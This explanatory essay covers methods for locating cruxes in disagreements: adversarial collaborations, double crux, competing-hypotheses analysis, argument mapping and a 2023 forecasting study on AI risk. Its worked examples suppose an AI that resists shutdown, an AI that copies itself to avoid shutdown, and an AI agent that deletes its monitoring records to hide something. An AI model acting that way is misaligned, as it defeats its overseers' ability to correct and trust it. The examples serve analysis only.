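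Kahneman thought people were judging how closely Linda resembled a stereotype. Ralph Hertwig thought the mistake would go away if the question asked for frequencies, such as how many of 100 women like Linda were bank tellers, and was worded unambiguously. "Bank tellers and feminists" could mean women who are both, or all the bank tellers plus all the feminists, as "friends and colleagues" does in an invitation.

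Hertwig and Kahneman looked for a wording on which their predictions differed, and chose "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". Hertwig expected this phrase to eliminate the effect. Kahneman accepted the phrase as a fair test but expected the effect to persist. Both expected "bank tellers who are" feminists to eliminate it. Mellers gave different phrases to different groups of students. In the first experiment, the students also estimated one "filler" category, high school teachers. Hertwig then proposed an experiment with no fillers, and Kahneman proposed one with five, in which students ranked all the categories before estimating them.

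| Average estimate, out of 100 women like Linda | One filler | No fillers (Hertwig's proposal) | Five fillers (Kahneman's proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| "and" phrase | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| "and are" phrase | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| "who are" phrase | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

A conjunction effect occurs when the estimate for a phrase is significantly higher than the one for bank tellers. With one filler, all three phrases produced the effect, including the one both men had expected not to. With no fillers, only "and" produced it, and with five, both "and" and "and are" did. Each man's prediction therefore held in the experiment he had proposed.

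If they had worked separately, each could have published his own experiment and claimed to be right, but the collaboration made them explain why the fillers mattered, which none of the three had foreseen. They agreed that fillers lead people to compare categories, which makes the mistake more likely. Kahneman concluded that ambiguity was not the cause, and that comparing categories encourages people to think in stereotypes. Hertwig replied that the choice of fillers could apparently make the effect appear or disappear, and that it was too early to rule out ambiguity.

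*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) later repeated the study. It found the effect with Linda and no support for Hertwig's ambiguity explanation. A parallel story about a man named James produced no effect, although it had produced one in two of the original experiments. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the overall outcome as mixed.

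Mellers and colleagues argued that a collaboration can succeed without agreement if it produces surprising results and testable hypotheses. They hadn't reached agreement themselves, so this standard favors them, but it is reasonable for finding cruxes. Their collaboration had replaced a broad dispute about human rationality with a narrower question about what happens when people compare categories.

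### Two theories of consciousness

A much larger collaboration tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is the ability of a network of neurons to influence itself, and the relevant network lies mainly toward the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is central to this process.

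*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska et al., 2025) describes the experiment. Advocates of both theories agreed with neutral researchers on the predictions and on what would count as passing or failing. Neutral teams then collected and analyzed the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. Researchers recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or, in 34 patients, electrodes inside the skull.

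| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read what a person sees from brain activity? | Predicted the back of the brain, with nothing added by prefrontal activity. Passed. | Predicted that prefrontal activity would reveal both the type of image and its orientation. It revealed the type, but mostly not the orientation. |
| What happens while the image stays in view? | Predicted activity lasting as long as the image. Some electrodes at the back recorded this, 25 out of 657. | Predicted a prefrontal burst when the image appeared and another when it vanished. None of 655 electrodes recorded both. |
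| Which areas synchronize? | Predicted sustained synchrony at the back of the brain. Researchers found only brief synchrony. | Predicted brief synchrony between prefrontal and image-specific areas. The main measure did not show this, but a secondary one did. |

Both theories failed tests that the collaborators had marked as critical beforehand. Weak equipment is unlikely to explain the missing second burst, because the same analysis detected that pattern in other parts of the brain.

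Even so, the consortium declined to give a verdict, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026), and advocates of the workspace theory published their own reading of the data. Ferrante and colleagues had warned that this could happen. Nobody can yet test the mathematical core of either theory directly, so they tested claims about where and when the brain does certain things. An advocate can revise the claim about location and keep the core. Prominent researchers from both camps have since joined another round. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan, which is to test the theories in monkeys and mice.

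People on either side of a disagreement about AI could make a failed prediction and keep their overall view. A skeptic who wrongly expected AI progress to stall could still think that capable systems will be easy to control. A concerned person who predicted a serious accident by a certain date could say that it is merely late. Agreeing on a test is not enough if both sides can lose it without changing their forecast of catastrophe much, so opponents also need to make conditional forecasts.

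### How often participants change their minds

Isch and colleagues contacted the 87 participants in 18 adversarial collaborations, and 29 people from 13 of them replied. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. One respondent said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider".

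No respondent thought the results had favored the opponent, and five complained that the opponent hadn't changed position enough. Isch and colleagues knew of no adversarial collaboration in which one side had admitted complete defeat. The reason may be stubbornness, or it may be that both sides usually start out partly right, as one arbiter of several projects thought.

Participants liked the method anyway. Twenty-seven of the 29 said they would do it again, nine of them only under the right circumstances, and nobody rated the resulting work worse than their other research. Several became more skeptical of their own field after seeing how easily researchers can design an experiment to support an argument.

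The survey probably makes the method look better than it is. Everyone who replied came from a project that had finished or nearly finished, and participants in the one known failure did not respond. Respondents also had to recall their earlier beliefs from memory. Isch and colleagues recommend surveying participants before and after a collaboration. This is easier when participants state their beliefs as probabilities, as they did in the 2023 collaboration on AI risk by Rosenberg and colleagues.

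### When no experiment is available

Ecologists and evolutionary biologists have come to the method late. In *From rivals to partners*, Gefaell and Uller (2026) propose it as a remedy for "point-scoring", in which proving a rival wrong becomes more important than assessing the evidence. They argue that researchers can overcome the obstacles to using it in these fields, but environmental science seems to have few completed projects to compare with psychology's.

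One obstacle is that many of the disputes are about concepts. Biologists disagree, for example, over whether evolutionary theory needs an "extended synthesis" that gives more weight to development and to the ways organisms alter their environments. Uller has argued that it does. Opponents can accept the same observations but argue that the existing theory already covers them. Gefaell told Lund University that such disputes need their own form of the method, which the two biologists call theoretical adversarial collaboration.

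*Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) provides a detailed template for such a collaboration. McQueen, a philosopher, and Müller, a physicist, developed it while criticizing each other's theories. One person, the advocate, defends a theory and the other, the critic, attacks it. The "theory" can also be an argument or a policy proposal, so the template could be applied to the case for AI catastrophe.

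Suppose the advocate defends the claim that a highly capable AI system would probably resist being shut down. The advocate and the critic first identify the claim's weak points and agree on what evidence or reasoning would shift each of their views. The critic then writes the strongest version of the claim in their own words and practices defending it, while the advocate corrects mistakes. The critic develops objections only after this step, and the advocate checks them for misunderstandings. The advocate must answer using ideas already in the published case for the claim, and the two repeat the exchange as often as necessary.

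The collaboration succeeds if the critic concedes that the claim survives, but only because of an argument that was new and not obvious, or if the advocate concedes that the claim needs revising or new supporting ideas. If the advocate can easily answer every objection from existing work, McQueen and Müller don't consider the result worth publishing.

McQueen and Müller have tried this on two theories, swapping the roles of advocate and critic in between. In one project, McQueen defended a proposal that consciousness causes quantum systems to settle into definite states, and Müller questioned whether anyone could still test it in practice. With a neutral mediator, they worked through the simplest possible case and found that the proposal needed surprisingly many extra terms in its equations, a specific drawback that McQueen learned of through the exercise.

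Two projects by the same willing pair are weak evidence that the template would work for people who distrust each other. The template also has a gap for AI risk, because the concessions are about the quality of an argument, not anyone's probability of catastrophe. Someone worried about AI could concede that an argument needs repair, repair it, and still put the probability of catastrophe at 25%. Asking both people for forecasts at the start and end, and for forecasts conditional on each disputed step, would show whether they had been arguing about a crux.

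### Double crux

Double crux is a conversational technique described in Sabien's handbook chapter for the Center for Applied Rationality. Two people restate their disagreement as a concrete claim, and each lists their own cruxes. They compare lists until they find a crux that they share but disagree about, then investigate it and, if necessary, start again from there. The technique requires no arbiter, data or publication.

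In an invented example, Ana puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and Ben puts it at 0.5%. Ben asks what would lower Ana's estimate. "If people could always overrule the AI systems running power grids and weapons factories," Ana says, "I'd be at about 4%. But I think competition will push people to give up that control." Ben realizes he has been assuming that no one would give it up. "If they did," he says, "I'd go to 5%."

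This is a double crux, since Ana and Ben disagree about whether people will keep the power to overrule these systems, and the answer would move both of them. To turn it into something they can investigate, Ana suggests checking whether any large grid operator has removed human overrides by 2030. Ben agrees, but says one operator would move him only to 1%, because others might not follow. This question is weaker than the one they care about, and even a definite answer to the larger question would not bring them to agreement. If people keep control, Ana will be at 4% and Ben still below 1%. But each now knows something about the other's reasoning that they could not have learned from their original numbers.

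Nobody seems to have published a controlled trial of double crux. The evidence is mostly reports from people who have taught or tried the technique, many of them at the center's own workshops, and they are likely to favor it. Results from adversarial collaborations can't substitute for a trial, since those researchers had shared data, a commitment to publish and usually an arbiter. A trial would not be hard to run. Researchers could randomly assign pairs of people who disagree to double crux or ordinary discussion, then measure how far their forecasts moved and whether each person could say what would change the other's mind.

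## Competing hypotheses and argument maps in intelligence analysis

Two opponents can look for a shared crux only if each knows what their own conclusion rests on, and often they don't. Intelligence agencies have long struggled with this problem. Their analysts draw conclusions from limited, ambiguous evidence, and other people then have to decide whether to believe them.

In *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, the closing chapter of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), Richards Heuer, a veteran of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), warns that analysts' conclusions may come from the assumptions they use to interpret the evidence rather than from the evidence itself. Assumptions about what another country sees as its national interest are especially risky. Heuer accepts that analysts have to make assumptions, but wants them to write their assumptions down and ask whether different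 ones would change their conclusions.

Tim van Gelder, an Australian philosopher who designs reasoning software, puts more of the blame on prose. Some claims in an argument support others, but a written report presents them one sentence after another. Readers have to work out which claims support which, and two readers may reach different answers without noticing. Van Gelder recommends drawing the argument's structure as a diagram.

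On both accounts, people keep disagreeing because they leave premises unstated, and the remedy is to write out the reasoning so that others can criticize it. This idea became official US policy after the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken reports of Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. In 2004 Congress required intelligence agencies to use what analysts now call structured analytic techniques.

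### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Heuer designed the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to pick a favorite explanation and then look for evidence that supports it. Such evidence may support the other explanations equally well. A fever, for example, is consistent with flu but also with most other infections, so it does little to show that a patient has flu.

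The technique has eight steps:

1. List all the plausible hypotheses.
2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses as columns and the evidence as rows. Working across one row at a time, rate how consistent the evidence is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to distinguish between the hypotheses.
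5. Add up only the negative ratings for each hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it ranks as most likely.
6. Check whether the ranking depends on a few critical items that might be wrong or misleading.
7. Report the likelihood of all the hypotheses, including the ones that did badly.
8. List future events that would suggest a different conclusion.

In an invented example, a software company finds that an hour of records is missing from the system that monitors its AI agent. The cause could be a storage fault, an outside intruder or the agent itself, which may have deleted the records to hide something. The matrix below shows an analyst's ratings. The percentages, which ACH doesn't require, are the analyst's estimates of how likely each piece of evidence would be if the hypothesis were true.

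| Evidence | Storage fault | Intruder | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap matches the hour when the agent was working | −1 (20%) | −1 (30%) | +2 (80%) |
| The access log shows no outside login | +2 (90%) | −2 (20%) | +2 (90%) |
| The storage system reported no error | −1 (30%) | +2 (80%) | +2 (90%) |
| **Sum of negative ratings** | **−2** | **−3** | **0** |

ACH ranks the agent as the most likely culprit, since no evidence counts against it. But suppose that storage faults cause 90% of such gaps, intruders 8% and agents 2%. These are the prior probabilities, meaning how likely each hypothesis was before the analyst saw the evidence. If the three pieces of evidence are independent, the analyst can multiply each prior by the percentages in its column:

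Storage fault: 90% × 20% × 90% × 30% = 4.86%

Intruder: 8% × 30% × 20% × 80% = 0.38%

Agent: 2% × 80% × 90% × 90% = 1.30%

Scaled to total 100%, these give a 74% chance of a storage fault, 6% of an intruder and 20% of deletion by the agent. The evidence has made deletion by the agent ten times more likely, but a storage fault is still the most likely explanation. ACH ranks the hypotheses in the wrong order because it doesn't include priors.

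It also makes little use of the strength of evidence. Suppose the analyst learns that only one storage fault in 10,000 goes unreported. The rating in that cell would change from −1 to −2, the lowest possible, and the total for a storage fault would drop only from −2 to −3, even though its probability would fall from 74% to about 0.1%.

Ignoring supporting evidence can also produce odd rankings. A hypothesis with four strongly supporting items and one strongly contradicting item scores −2. It ranks below a hypothesis with no supporting items and one weakly contradicting item, which scores −1.

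The missing priors are the most serious flaw for someone trying to explain a disagreement. A second analyst could agree with every rating and percentage in the table but think that agents cause 30% of such gaps and storage faults 62%. This analyst should conclude that there is an 84% chance that the agent caused the gap, compared with the first analyst's 20%, even though their matrices would be identical.

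### Tests on analysts

Early tests of ACH had mixed results. In 2000, Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, compared ACH with less formal approaches and found that ACH had a significant advantage. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) drew attention to his paper. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) tested 24 people and found that ACH reduced confirmation bias only in those without professional experience of analysis. The experienced analysts had shown less bias to begin with.

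*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports the most detailed test of ACH. Researchers randomly divided 50 analysts at a British intelligence organization into two groups. One group had half a day of ACH training and then used the technique on a test case. The other group worked on the case however they liked and had the training afterward.

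The case concerned a captured man who belonged to one of four fictional tribes. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population, which ranged from 5% to 45%. They also knew 12 of the man's characteristics, such as which languages he spoke, and how common each was in each tribe. The right answer was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46%.

| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
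|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 pieces of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered which evidence best distinguished the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

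The totals differ because the researchers couldn't assess everyone on every measure. ACH made analysts more thorough but no more accurate. It also seems to have distracted them from the population shares, which were the priors here.

The researchers also asked the analysts for the probability that the man belonged to each tribe. The four answers should have added up to 100%, but their total averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other. The typical error on each probability was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Rescaling each person's answers to total 100% reduced the average error across all 50 analysts from 23 points to 13, a much larger effect than ACH had.

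Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting only inconsistent evidence. Another 19 weighed evidence on both sides, which is arguably better reasoning. The experiment therefore tested ACH as analysts use it after a short course, and its inventor might object that they hadn't really used it. Official versions of ACH also vary. One British defense manual, Dhami and colleagues note, tells analysts to score how likely the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true and then add up all the scores, which is a different method.

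Another objection is that real intelligence problems don't come with exact percentages. The researchers reply that exact percentages should have helped, and that they see no reason why a technique that fails on an easy problem would succeed on a messy one. This reply is reasonable but not decisive, because ACH might be most useful when there is too much evidence to keep in mind or when nobody has listed the hypotheses. In the test case, by contrast, the researchers supplied the evidence and the hypotheses on a couple of sheets of paper.

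Martha Whitesmith, a British researcher, tested the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office teaches to British analysts, using a more realistic case based on the intelligence about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. The method had no statistically significant effect on confirmation bias, or on the tendency to weigh evidence differently depending on when it appears. The possibility that someone was lying had the most influence on whether participants judged information credible. According to a reader's notes on the annotation website Hypothesis (2024), only seven of the 46 participants were intelligence analysts, and the rest were university staff and students. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

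A larger trial with 191 law students also found no advantage. Students trained in ACH and students who had only read about cognitive bias looked for similar evidence about a suspect and gave similar estimates of the suspect's guilt. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix.

The same notes on Hypothesis defend Heuer by suggesting that analysts may show little confirmation bias in these experiments because the profession has already absorbed his warnings. That would explain why ACH had little bias to remove, but not why analysts who used it were less likely to consider the population shares.

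### Checking assumptions

The key assumptions check is simpler. A team writes down its main conclusion and everything that must be true for it to hold. For each assumption, the members ask why they believe it, what could make it false and whether the conclusion would still hold without it. They then separate the well-supported assumptions from the doubtful ones and list for research any doubtful ones that the conclusion depends on.

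The October 2002 manhunt for a sniper near Washington shows why listing assumptions can be worthwhile. Many investigators and commentators assumed that the sniper was a white man acting alone, and the public was told to look out for a white van or truck. The killers turned out to be two Black males, one of them a teenager, in a blue car. People could have recognized these beliefs as assumptions just by listing them, without new evidence.

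The technique's weakness is that people have trouble listing assumptions they don't know they are making. An outsider who disagrees may see them more easily, so several techniques introduce an opponent. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a manual for analysts, includes devil's advocacy, in which someone builds the best possible case against a strongly held view. According to *Smart, Savvy, Insightful*, a guide to analysis for homeland security, the Vatican created the role in 1587 so that someone would argue against each candidate for sainthood.

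A devil's advocate may be a poor substitute for a real dissenter. In a 2001 experiment, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups produced more and better solutions when someone sincerely disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. A devil's advocate can also choose objections that are easy to answer. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a 0.1% chance will probably learn more from a person who puts it at 25% than from a colleague who pretends to.

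### Team A and Team B

The most famous attempt to use real dissenters was in 1976. Members of a presidential advisory board thought the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union. George H. W. Bush, then the agency's director, agreed to let outsiders write their own assessment from the same classified evidence. The government's analysts became Team A. The outsiders became Team B, which had three panels, on Soviet air defenses, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led the panel on objectives, which caused most of the controversy.

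Pipes's panel criticized the official estimates for "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like American ones. It argued that the CIA had counted missiles and bombers carefully but took for granted that Moscow, like Washington, wanted enough weapons to deter an attack and regarded nuclear war as unwinnable. The panel gave more weight to Soviet military writings and concluded that Soviet leaders sought superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war.

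Both teams had access to the same photographs and intercepts, so much of their dispute had to come from how they interpreted them. A large part of that difference came from an assumption about Soviet intentions that the official estimates had not examined enough. Analysts still learn to watch for mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary thinks as they do.

But the panel's own assumptions were no better tested. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the actual number. When the panel found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, it suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one already. By this reasoning, finding a weapon and failing to find it are both evidence of danger, so neither result can count against a high estimate of Soviet strength.

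The choice of members made a hawkish conclusion likely. The organizers picked people who were more pessimistic about Soviet aims than the official estimates were, and they set up no panel of people who were less alarmed. A Senate committee later criticized the panel for representing only one segment of opinion. The exercise could show which assumptions would justify greater alarm, but the members' agreement was no evidence that those assumptions were true. A third team, chosen for its doubts about the Soviet threat, could have shown readers whether the official estimates also relied on unexamined assumptions that overstated the threat.

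Unlike adversarial collaborators, the two sides also never agreed on what evidence would settle their disagreement. They had found something close to a crux, whether Soviet leaders believed they could win a nuclear war, but neither had committed to changing its estimate if it turned out to be wrong about this.

### How to build an argument map

ACH treats evidence as a list. Van Gelder objected that this leaves out much of the reasoning, because a piece of evidence is usually consistent or inconsistent with a hypothesis only in combination with other claims, and the matrix has no place for those claims or for arguments about them. *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), an article published by the CIA, makes a related criticism of approaches that focus only on the analyst's mental processes, and recommends drawing more on the philosophical study of knowledge.

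In an argument map, the conclusion sits in a box at the top and the reasons for it sit underneath, with one claim in each box. Lines show which claims support or oppose which others. Premises that support a claim only in combination sit side by side under a single line, and separate reasons get separate lines. Any premise can have its own reasons and objections below it.

Van Gelder teaches two checks for finding missing premises. First, every important term in the conclusion must also appear in a premise, because otherwise the premises don't support that part of the conclusion. Second, every important term in a premise must also appear in the conclusion or in another premise of the same reason.

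Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American analysts took the presence of a certain kind of tanker truck as a sign of chemical weapons. A small map of the argument, written as a list, would look like this:

- **Conclusion:** Iraq is storing chemical weapons at this depot.
  - **Premise 1:** A tanker truck of this type is parked at the depot.
  - **Premise 2 (unstated):** Trucks of this type come to a depot only when chemical weapons are there.
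    - **Objection to premise 2:** Iraqi forces also use the trucks to carry water.

An analyst might have written only the conclusion and premise 1. The checks show that something is missing, because chemical weapons appear only in the conclusion and the truck only in premise 1. Premise 2 connects them, and it looks doubtful once it is written down. Two analysts who agree that the truck is there can now see that they disagree about what such trucks are for, which they can investigate.

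Drawing an argument map also involves interpretation. If someone writes the missing premise as "trucks of this type usually come to a depot because chemical weapons are there", the water trucks become a weaker objection. People on both sides of a dispute therefore need to approve the wording, including in the maps researchers have drawn of the argument for AI catastrophe.

### Tests of argument mapping

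Most of the evidence on argument mapping comes from classrooms. Van Gelder and colleagues at the University of Melbourne reported in 2004 that students who practiced mapping for a semester gained roughly 0.8 standard deviations on a test of critical thinking, well above what they considered normal for a semester of university. They did not randomly assign students to the course, so some of the gain may have come from motivated students, good teaching or the amount of practice.

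Simon Cullen and colleagues ran a stronger study at Princeton, *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (2018). In a 12-week seminar, students used software to map passages from philosophy papers, did weekly exercises and received individual feedback. Before and after the course, they and a comparison group answered logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. The seminar students improved by 0.71 standard deviations more than the comparison group, so a typical seminar student improved more than about three quarters of the comparison students.

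Graders who did not know which students had taken the seminar also compared its final essays with essays from a parallel lecture course. They rated the seminar students' work 0.87 standard deviations higher and found that those students understood the arguments better. This study wasn't randomized either, and a seminar with weekly personal feedback might outperform a lecture course even without argument maps.

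Dhami and colleagues describe a smaller experiment, with 20 students, that extended analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to address unstated premises, the main concern of argument mapping. Some students used a version of ACH that prompted them to state their premises and consider standard critical questions about them. They made their assumptions more explicit than students using plain ACH, and their reasoning was more complete and easier to repeat. It remains unclear whether their conclusions were more accurate.

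Van Gelder later helped lead SWARM, a Melbourne project funded by the US intelligence community's research agency. On its online platform, members of a group each wrote their own analysis of a problem in ordinary prose, without having to draw maps. They commented on and rated one another's work, then improved the best draft together. The developers reported that, in trials with intelligence-style problems, groups using the platform produced better-reasoned reports than analysts using their usual methods. The trials mostly measured how well people argued in writing, so a group could score well and still reach the wrong answer. They also tested the platform as a whole, so the benefit may have come from having several people work on one report.

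### Transparency and the point of disagreement

Defenders of these techniques often say that accuracy is the wrong test. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls the method effective but also recommends it for controversial issues on which analysts want to leave an audit trail showing what they considered and how they reached their judgment. *A Tradecraft Primer* illustrates the method with a matrix comparing four kinds of group that might have carried out the 1995 sarin gas attack on the Tokyo subway. A reader who disagrees with the conclusion can use the matrix to find which rating to dispute.

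This defense is fair, and it fits what someone looking for cruxes wants, but it depends on the record accurately reflecting the analyst's reasoning. In the British experiment, nine of the 25 analysts using ACH reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own matrix, and only one of the 25 applied the rating scale consistently across the evidence. An opponent who disputed a rating in one of those nine matrices might have been arguing about something that didn't affect the conclusion.

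Very few researchers have tested whether the techniques help people find where they disagree. Heuer believed that ACH could do this for a group and make disagreements less personal, but Dhami and colleagues found little evidence either way. The closest experiment is Convertino, Billman and colleagues' *The CACHE study* (2008), in which nine groups of three students used a collaborative version of ACH. Groups whose members started with different views showed less confirmation bias than like-minded groups. That supports putting people who disagree in the same group, but the study had no comparison groups working without ACH. It also measured only bias and how much information people covered, not whether members could identify the source of their differences.

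The last step of ACH, in which analysts identify future events that would change their conclusion, comes closest to naming a crux. Eighteen of the trained British analysts listed a total of 68 such events. The researchers judged that 22 would tend to confirm the analyst's conclusion, 19 would tend to disconfirm it, and 27 could do either, depending on the circumstances. Those 27 can't serve as cruxes until someone specifies which outcomes would support the conclusion and which would count against it.

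A good map can also fail to reveal a single crux because none exists. Suppose a concerned person and a skeptic agree that AI catastrophe requires five things to happen. The concerned person gives each a 75% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and the skeptic gives each 25%. Multiplying these produces forecasts of about 24% and 0.1%, close to the two camps' starting medians in the 2023 collaboration on AI risk. If the skeptic accepted the 75% figure for one of the five, the skeptic's forecast would rise only to 0.3%.

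## The 2023 study of AI risk and its measures of a crux

Even when a disagreement has no single crux, each premise may account for a measurable share of it. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to measure these shares in an adversarial collaboration on AI risk from April 1 to May 31, 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues asked 11 skeptics and 11 concerned experts to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their forecasts for 2100.

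The "ultimate question", or U, was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Existential catastrophes included extinction and a collapse, beginning before 2100, that kept the world's population below one million or its annual output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

### The two camps

The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all from the institute's 2022 tournament, where they had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. They had also impressed the researchers or other participants with their reasoning and willingness to collaborate.

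For the concerned camp, the researchers looked for people likely to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. They began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that paid for the study, then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Several of the people they found also had good short-term forecasting records.

Open Philanthropy influenced the skeptics' preparation too. The skeptics read *Most Important Century*, Holden Karnofsky's essay series on why AI might make this century decisive, along with other material that the funder's staff recommended. Most also attended three one-hour sessions with AI risk experts from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy.

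This was a sensible way to ensure the skeptics heard a strong case for concern, since critics of the tournament had complained that nobody made one. But a funder with a different network might have found concerned people with different arguments, and so different cruxes. Preparation was also uneven, with the median skeptic spending 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spending 31.

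Everyone in the concerned camp was a domain expert, while most skeptics were generalists, so differences between the camps might reflect their training rather than their views on AI. First forecasts also varied widely within each camp, from 0.0000001% to 3% among the skeptics and from 4% to 65% among the concerned participants, so the closest members of the two camps were only one percentage point apart.

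### From 250 ideas to 37 questions

Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp. The two summarized each other's views and then tried to come up with cruxes together. Moderators ran about 35 of these one-hour calls. Between calls, participants argued on an online forum. The moderators opened threads there on topics such as robotics and policy, and stepped in a few times when people became combative.

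The participants and researchers produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks the researchers picked about 11 of the most promising and quickly turned them into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the resulting 33 questions. They spent about an hour on each of four other questions, which were worded more carefully and covered AI regulation, dangerous AI capabilities, incidents in which AI kills growing numbers of people, and explosive economic growth. The growth question resolves in 2070 and the others by 2030. The researchers chose which ideas to pursue, so the best crux may have been among the 200 or so they dropped.

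For each possible crux, C, a participant gave two numbers: the probability that the answer would be yes, P(C), and the probability of catastrophe if it was, P(U|C). The researchers then worked out what the participant ought to think if the answer was no:

P(U|not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U|C)] / [1 − P(C)]

### Value of information

Value of information (VOI) measures how much one person expects to learn about U from the answer to C. It relies on a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is easiest to understand through scoring. Suppose that forecasters score the logarithm of whatever probability they gave to the outcome that occurs. The divergence is the number of points a person should expect to lose by keeping an old forecast, *q*, when a new one, *p*, is right:

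D(*p*, *q*) = *p* × log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) × log[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)]

VOI is the average divergence over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is:

VOI = P(C) × D[P(U|C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U|not C), P(U)]

In an example from the study, Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her forecast will rise to 28%, which implies that it will fall to 15.7% if it doesn't. With base-10 logarithms, the calculation is:

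If yes: 0.28 × log(0.28/0.20) + 0.72 × log(0.72/0.80) = 0.00797

If no: 0.157 × log(0.157/0.20) + 0.843 × log(0.843/0.80) = 0.00267

VOI: (0.35 × 0.00797) + (0.65 × 0.00267) = 0.0045

This number means little by itself, so the researchers compare it with the most that Alice could learn. A perfect crystal ball would tell her whether the catastrophe will happen. She gives the catastrophe a 20% probability, so the crystal ball's VOI would be 0.2 × log(1/0.2) + 0.8 × log(1/0.8), or 0.217. The VOI of her question about self-copying AI is 2.08% of that, which makes it about as informative as the concerned camp's better questions.

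The percentage matters more than the study's explanation suggests. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% was often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. But the divergence alone is smaller for the first move (0.00017) than for the second (0.0015). The first move scores higher only after each divergence is divided by the maximum for its starting forecast, which gives 4.9% for the first and 0.8% for the second. Raw VOI therefore makes almost any question look unimportant to skeptics, so comparisons between the camps should use the percentage.

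A question can score a high percentage without settling the dispute. In one of the study's examples, a skeptic starts with a forecast of 1% and would move to 3.37% if the answer were yes or 0.41% if it were no. The question would provide nearly a tenth of the most this skeptic could learn, but either answer would leave the skeptic's forecast far below that of a typical concerned forecaster.

The study also reports how informative each participant's own best question was. The median was 5.29% of the maximum for the concerned camp and 9.53% for the skeptics. These figures are probably too high because each participant's value is the largest of more than 30 hasty judgments, and the largest of many noisy numbers tends to be an overestimate.

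### Value of discrimination

Value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much the answer to a yes-or-no question should narrow or widen the gap between two people's forecasts. It is the divergence between their present forecasts minus the divergence expected once they learn the answer. Each divergence is calculated in both directions and summed. The expected divergence is the average of the divergences after a yes and after a no, weighted by how likely each answer is. A question with a positive VOD is a "convergent" crux, and one with a negative VOD is a "divergent" crux.

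The two people usually disagree about P(C), the probability of a yes, so the researchers convert each person's estimate to odds, take the geometric mean of the two and convert the result back to a probability.

In another of the study's examples, the crux is whether AI will transform economic growth by 2030. This time Alice starts as a skeptic.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction through AI now | 1% | 40% |
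| Chance that AI transforms growth | 1% | 44% |
| Chance of extinction if it does | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of extinction if it doesn't | about 0.1% | about 0.7% |

Alice's odds on transformed growth are 1 to 99, or 0.0101, and Bob's are 44 to 56, or 0.786. The geometric mean is 0.089, which is a probability of 8.2%. The divergence between their forecasts of extinction is now 0.710. It would fall to zero if growth were transformed and to 0.005 if it were not, so its expected value is about 0.005. VOD is therefore 0.705, or 99.3% of the present divergence. Nearly all of their apparently large disagreement about extinction comes from their disagreement about growth.

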